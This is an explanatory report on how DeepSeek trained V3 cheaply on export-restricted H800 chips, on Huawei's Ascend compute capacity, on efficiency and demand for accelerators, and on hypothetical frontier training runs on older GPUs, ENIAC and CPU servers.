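No leading laboratory has had to do without accelerators, but Chinese companies have had to use restricted ones. Since October 2022, US export controls have barred Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 that multiplies matrices just as fast but exchanges data with other GPUs in the same server at less than half the speed. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a language model it trained on H800s at a stated cost of $5.6 million.

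### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million GPU-hours, extending the model to longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. The total of 2.788 million GPU-hours equals about 57 days on the whole cluster. DeepSeek estimated the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

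DeepSeek notes that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. It also leaves out wages and the cost of R1, the reasoning model whose answers DeepSeek used in post-training. At the three AI companies that Denain and Wu studied, final training runs made up 10–23% of R&D compute spending. If DeepSeek followed the same pattern, its R&D compute spending would total $25–58 million. Buying the GPUs at an assumed $30,000 each would have cost about $61 million.

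The run was still cheap for what it produced. DeepSeek's tests put the model above all other open models and roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so by the standard rule its pretraining took

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is half the computation used to train the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and about a twelfth of that used for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024. Each GPU averaged 343 trillion FLOP/s, or 35% of its 16-bit peak. This utilisation is ordinary for a large run, so the low cost came mainly from needing little computation.

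### Four ways to save

The largest saving in arithmetic came from the mixture-of-experts design. Nearly every layer of V3 has 256 experts, and a router chooses eight of them for each token. Another expert processes every token. The model therefore uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and a dense network of the same size would need about 18 times as much arithmetic. Routers tend to overuse a few experts, which leaves the GPUs that hold the others idle. To prevent this, DeepSeek added an adjustable bonus to each expert's score when the router made its choice. After every training step, it lowered the bonus for overloaded experts and raised it for the rest.

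DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers, so each token's data had to be sent to the GPUs that held the right experts. Moving the data took about as long as the calculations, so GPUs that alternated between the two would have spent about half their time waiting. DeepSeek's scheduling program, DualPipe, feeds small batches into the model from both ends, so that a GPU can calculate with one batch while it sends the data for another.

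DeepSeek did most of the matrix multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which can double a matrix engine's speed. An 8-bit number has at most 256 possible values, so software rescales each group of numbers to fit the available range. If one number in a group is very large, the small ones can be rounded to zero. DeepSeek limited this error by using small groups, such as blocks of 128 × 128 weights. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training.

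The fourth method, multi-head latent attention, mainly reduces the memory needed to run the finished model. V3 has 128 attention heads, which compare tokens in different ways. An ordinary transformer with heads of this size would store 32,768 numbers per layer for every token in its key-value cache. V3 instead stores a summary of 512 numbers, from which it can recalculate the heads' keys and values, and 64 numbers for the token's position. This makes the cache 57 times smaller. Over all 61 layers, the cache takes up about 0.07 megabytes per token at 16 bits, roughly half as much as for the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives a smaller reduction of up to 93.3%, or 15-fold, because the comparison is with an older DeepSeek model that already had a fairly small cache.

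### Which methods depended on the H800

DeepSeek had already used the mixture of experts and the compressed cache in its previous model, and both would save work on almost any hardware. Several details of V3 fit the H800 much more closely:

- Data moved at 160 gigabytes a second within a server but only 50 between servers, so DeepSeek sent each token to at most four servers. The data crossed the slow network once per server, and the fast links then passed it on to the experts there.
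- An H800 has 132 processing blocks, and DeepSeek reserved 20 of them for communication. It gave up 15% of each chip's blocks to keep the rest busy.
- The H800's matrix engines kept only about 14 bits of precision when they added up 8-bit products. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek's program therefore moved the running total to the GPU's ordinary cores after every 128 products and continued the sum there at 32 bits.

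Export controls explain only part of this. The low precision in sums is a weakness of the whole H100 generation. The four-server limit would also make sense on unrestricted chips, since Epoch AI lists links within a server of H100s as nine times faster than links between servers. The H800's slower links made careful scheduling more valuable, but any developer who wanted to save money had reason to do it.

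Some of these savings would also apply to CPUs, since a mixture of experts cuts the arithmetic on any chip. The CPU-only supercomputer LineShine could pretrain V3 in about 25 days at the speed it reached on its Earth-observation model. That estimate assumes LineShine could handle the traffic between experts equally well, which would be difficult.

### DeepSeek-V4 and Huawei's Ascend chips

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two successors to V3. V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token and trained on 33 trillion tokens, which takes about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as V3. V4-Flash uses 13 billion parameters per token and trained on 32 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter less than V3. Even so, before post-training V4-Flash beat the newer V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic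 per token as V3.2 and a tenth as much cache. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro is three to six months behind the best closed models on reasoning tests.

The V4 paper also works out how fast the links between chips need to be. For each token sent to an expert, a chip performs 6 × h × d FLOP and moves 3 × h bytes, where h is the width of the model and d the width of the expert. Communication can hide completely behind calculation if the ratio of the chip's arithmetic speed to its link speed is no higher than

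6hd ÷ 3h = 2d = 6,144 FLOP per byte.

A chip that performs 1,000 trillion FLOP/s thus needs links of about 163 gigabytes a second, and faster links add little. DeepSeek got almost exactly this speed inside its H800 servers. Good software can therefore remove much of the handicap that the first US rules imposed by limiting link speed. In October 2023, the US replaced that limit with thresholds based on arithmetic speed, which also stopped sales of the H800.

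DeepSeek tested its method of overlapping communication and calculation on both Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend accelerators, and found that it made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.7 times faster. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the software it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips for its customers. In DeepSeek's own figures for live traffic, quoted in *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (连, 2026), inputs averaged 98,000 tokens, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and output then ran at 138 tokens a second. These results show that Ascend chips can serve a strong model well, but training puts heavier demands on software and on the links between chips.

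Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and prone to bugs. It predicts that Chinese developers will keep training on Western chips when they can get them, and on Chinese chips at a higher cost when they cannot. Both options are accelerators. For commercial language models, Chinese companies that lost access to Nvidia's best chips have mostly looked for other accelerators rather than switching to CPUs, although LineShine shows that China can build large CPU-only machines.

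### How much computing power Huawei can supply

In November 2026, Cottier and Bye estimated in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, had about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs in operation. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, worked out how much electricity the buildings could use, and combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. A 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, so the total is equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

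That was about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* raised its estimate for the American site to 1,475,000 H100-equivalents on 27 November, which lowers the share to 5.5%. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the Chinese site cost $6.4 billion and its computers use 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.3 kilowatts for an H100 and its share of a server.

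Even so, Horinger is large enough for a frontier-scale run. At 40% utilisation, 81,000 H100s would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 36 days. Colossus 2 would need two days if one run could use all of it. Colossus 2's owner and customers can therefore run many more experiments, or serve many more users, in the time Huawei's site takes to train one model.

A report of a much larger Chinese site is hard to reconcile with these estimates. James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, relays a claim that the Chinese developer Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt site that uses only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it. At Horinger's power consumption per chip, a full gigawatt would support nearly 500,000 H100-equivalents, six times Horinger's total. But the article describes Z.ai's clusters as having around 10,000 chips each, so the gigawatt is probably what the site could eventually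 use.

Huawei's main problem is the number of chips it can make. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put its output of computing power at roughly 4% of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping export controls, also estimates 4% for 2026 and projects 2% for 2027. Epoch AI expects China's supply of high-bandwidth memory to improve, reducing Nvidia's advantage in memory from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Together, the 2028 figures imply that Huawei would produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia.

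### Did efficiency reduce the demand for accelerators?

If a better algorithm cuts the computation needed for a task to a third, total demand for computation falls only if people do less than three times as many tasks, and they may do far more. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal because they made steam power worthwhile for many new purposes.

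AI seems to have followed the same pattern. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) finds that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Earlier estimates in *The Price of Progress* and from Epoch AI suggest that inference becomes three times more efficient each year while demand for tokens grows roughly tenfold, which would raise the need for computation by a factor of 10 ÷ 3, or 3.3. Both estimates are rough, so the exact match is luck. DeepSeek used three times as much computation on V4-Pro as on V3, despite its better methods. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has put off selling AI chips abroad because it cannot meet Chinese demand.

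Efficiency has not reduced demand enough to stop the total from rising, but it may not have caused the growth. Investors were already buying chips rapidly before DeepSeek-V3, and they might have bought even more if models had stayed inefficient.

Lockwood (2026) raises a different objection in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*. Lockwood, who helped run training clusters at Microsoft before moving to the data-storage company VAST, argues that OpenAI's very large model of February 2025 was a disappointment. It cost 15 times as much per token as GPT-4o, and OpenAI withdrew it within months, while a reasoning model that had probably needed a smaller cluster succeeded. He thinks companies are still building enormous clusters largely because they committed to them years ago.

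Lockwood calls his account part fact, part extrapolation and part editorial. His argument concerns the size of individual clusters, not whether training needs accelerators. He points out that a month on 10,000 GPUs uses the same number of GPU-hours as three days on 100,000. Smaller clusters would make training easier for companies with fewer chips, but they would still want accelerators.

### Who gains from efficiency, and when

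Pilz and colleagues illustrate their model of access and performance effects with three groups: large investors who try to advance the frontier, secondary companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academics with small budgets. All three start below the performance needed for some "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investors reach it first, then the secondary companies, and finally the individuals and academics.

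Suppose the leaders spend $100 million on a training run, secondary companies $5 million and individuals $100,000, and the cost of Capability X falls threefold a year. If the leaders can just afford it today, the secondary companies will reach it in 2.7 years and the individuals in 6.3. After 2.7 years, the leaders' $100 million will buy performance that would cost $2 billion today.

The simple version of the model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone has the same algorithms, and that people can use only AI models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues later relax all three assumptions. Leading companies have raised their spending fastest and keep many of their algorithms secret, which widens their advantage, but some developers release their models' parameters, which reduces it. DeepSeek publishes both its methods and its models, so it spreads capabilities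 much faster than one would expect from its own training costs. A company that downloads V4-Flash needs enough hardware to run it but doesn't have to pretrain it.

The leaders can also lose their advantage when better performance stops being useful. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget adds almost nothing. But in a contest such as algorithmic trading, even a slightly better model can win most of the rewards.

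The model implies that chip controls delay a given capability more than they prevent it. If controls make computation five times as expensive for a Chinese developer, better algorithms offset this in 19 months if they halve the computation required every eight months, or in eight months at Epoch AI's faster rate of 3.6 months per halving. The delay lasts as long as the cost difference does, and it grows if the leaders' supply of chips increases faster. Widening the gap from 25-fold to 100-fold, for example, would add between 7 and 16 months.

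DeepSeek estimates that it is three to six months behind, a shorter lag than any of these figures. One possible reason is that DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia chips nearly as good as the unrestricted version. Followers can also learn from the leaders' published work and from the answers the leaders' models give, and benchmarks may make followers look closer than they are. A country's share of the world's chips is a poor guide to how many months its best model is behind.

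Controls may have a more lasting effect on how much a country can use AI. Pilz and colleagues note that computing power also determines how many copies of a model a developer can run. Two countries with equally good models would still differ greatly if one could run 25 times as many agents or research experiments. Pilz and colleagues also argue that dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in the largest investors' models, so governments that monitor the biggest clusters would have some time to prepare before those capabilities spread.

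Forecasters need to predict two dates for each capability. The date when someone first achieves it depends largely on how much the leaders spend and how well their methods work. The date when many others can achieve it depends on how quickly costs fall and whether anyone releases a model. DeepSeek-V3 was strong evidence about the second date but much weaker evidence about the first, because it matched existing models.

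### GPT-4 on the graphics cards of 2012

Older chips also provide a test of how much the latest accelerators matter. Epoch AI simulated the largest training run possible on Nvidia's GTX 580, the gaming card used to train AlexNet in 2012. The card has no matrix engine and performs 1.58 trillion FLOP/s. The simulation models how data would move between the cards and finds the best way to divide the work. In the simulation, 16 million cards could have performed 10²⁶ FLOP in three months while staying above 80% of their maximum achievable utilisation.

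At about $300 each, the cards would have cost around $5 billion. The roughly 20,000 A100 GPUs that OpenAI used for GPT-4 cost about $400 million, a twelfth as much. This may overstate the cost of training GPT-4 on old cards, because The Decoder's *GPT-4 could have been trained on 2012 GPUs* puts its training compute at 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. At the lower end, 1.6 million cards would have been enough.

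The $5 billion covers only the cards. Epoch AI also had to guess some of the hardware specifications, including network delays. At 244 watts each, 16 million cards would draw 3.9 gigawatts before counting servers or cooling. If each card failed once every five years on average, one would fail in the cluster every ten seconds. The simulation also assumes that Nvidia could have delivered 16 million units of one expensive card, and that engineers in 2012 knew how to build and train a transformer.

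Even with these limits, the result suggests that a frontier-scale run does not strictly need matrix engines or low-precision numbers. It is less informative about CPUs. One core of a good desktop CPU from 2009 multiplied matrices at 23 billion FLOP/s, so the same run would have needed about 550 million cores for three months, even with no time lost to communication. That is 34,000 times as many cores as Google used for its YouTube experiment.

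### Claude Opus on ENIAC

MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* extends the comparison to much older computers. It assumes a current model such as Anthropic's Claude Opus takes about 10²⁶ FLOP to train. ENIAC, the US Army's general-purpose computer of 1946, performed about 500 FLOP/s. Training the model on copies of ENIAC would have cost around $9 billion trillion in today's money, or 70 million times the world's current annual output.

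For 2012, the article's estimate is $12 billion, based on Titan, then the world's fastest supercomputer. Renting H100s today would cost $105 million, or 114 times less. Between 1946 and 2012, the cost fell about 720 billion-fold by the article's figures, although its text gives 719 trillion. Almost all of the improvement therefore came before the deep-learning boom, and for most of that period it came from improving ordinary processors.

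MIT FutureTech reached the $12 billion figure by spreading Titan's price over its seven-year life and assuming 25% utilisation, so it is not what a buyer in 2012 would have had to pay upfront. At that utilisation, the training would take 67 Titans running for seven years. Finishing in three months would take nearly 1,900 Titans, at a purchase price of over $180 billion, and other users would have to pay for the machines afterwards. Titan also got about 90% of its speed from 18,688 Nvidia GPUs, so it is not an example of a CPU machine.

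### A frontier run on today's CPU servers

The same estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP shows what training a current frontier model on CPUs would involve. The calculation uses the two-processor Xeon server from the GPT-2 comparison, with the same assumptions about costs, power and utilisation. It performs about 105 trillion FLOP/s with its matrix engines, or 13 trillion with vector instructions. To finish in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the number of servers with matrix engines would have to be

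10²⁶ ÷ (1.05 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 123,000.

The table compares this with the same servers without matrix engines and with H100s at 40% utilisation. It uses an assumed price of $40,000 for an H100 and its share of a server. The cost of the run is rental at $1.50 an hour for each H100, or electricity plus 90 days' share of the purchase price for the CPUs.

| | CPUs with matrix engines | CPUs with vector instructions | H100s |
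|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 123,000 servers | 974,000 servers | 32,500 GPUs |
| Power without cooling | 184 megawatts | 1,460 megawatts | 41 megawatts |
| Purchase price | $6.1 billion | $49 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Cost of the run | $420 million | $3.3 billion | $105 million |

With matrix engines, the training run would cost about four times as much as on H100s. A few of the largest technology companies could afford that if they had no alternative. Without matrix engines, it would cost over 30 times as much and need almost two million processors.

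The CPU figures are probably too low, because they assume that over 100,000 servers could work together without further loss of efficiency. At the speed LineShine reached in real training, finishing in 90 days would take about eight such machines, and they would draw 350 megawatts, nearly twice the estimate in the table. A developer would also need several times as much computing power for research.

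Training an efficient model just behind the frontier would cost far less. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 in 90 days would take about 4,000 of the servers, using their matrix engines. The servers would cost $200 million to buy, and the run's share of that would be about $14 million, 2.5 times DeepSeek's stated cost. This estimate again excludes the extra communication between so many servers, which would matter even more here because DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model.

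The frontier will also become harder to reach on CPUs if training runs keep growing. With growth of 4.4-fold a year, the largest run in two years would need about 19 times as much computation as today's. If CPU servers offered twice as much computation per dollar by then, buying enough of them to finish that run in 90 days would cost about $60 billion. The accelerators for the same run would cost about $11 billion if their performance per dollar kept improving at its recent rate of 49% a year.
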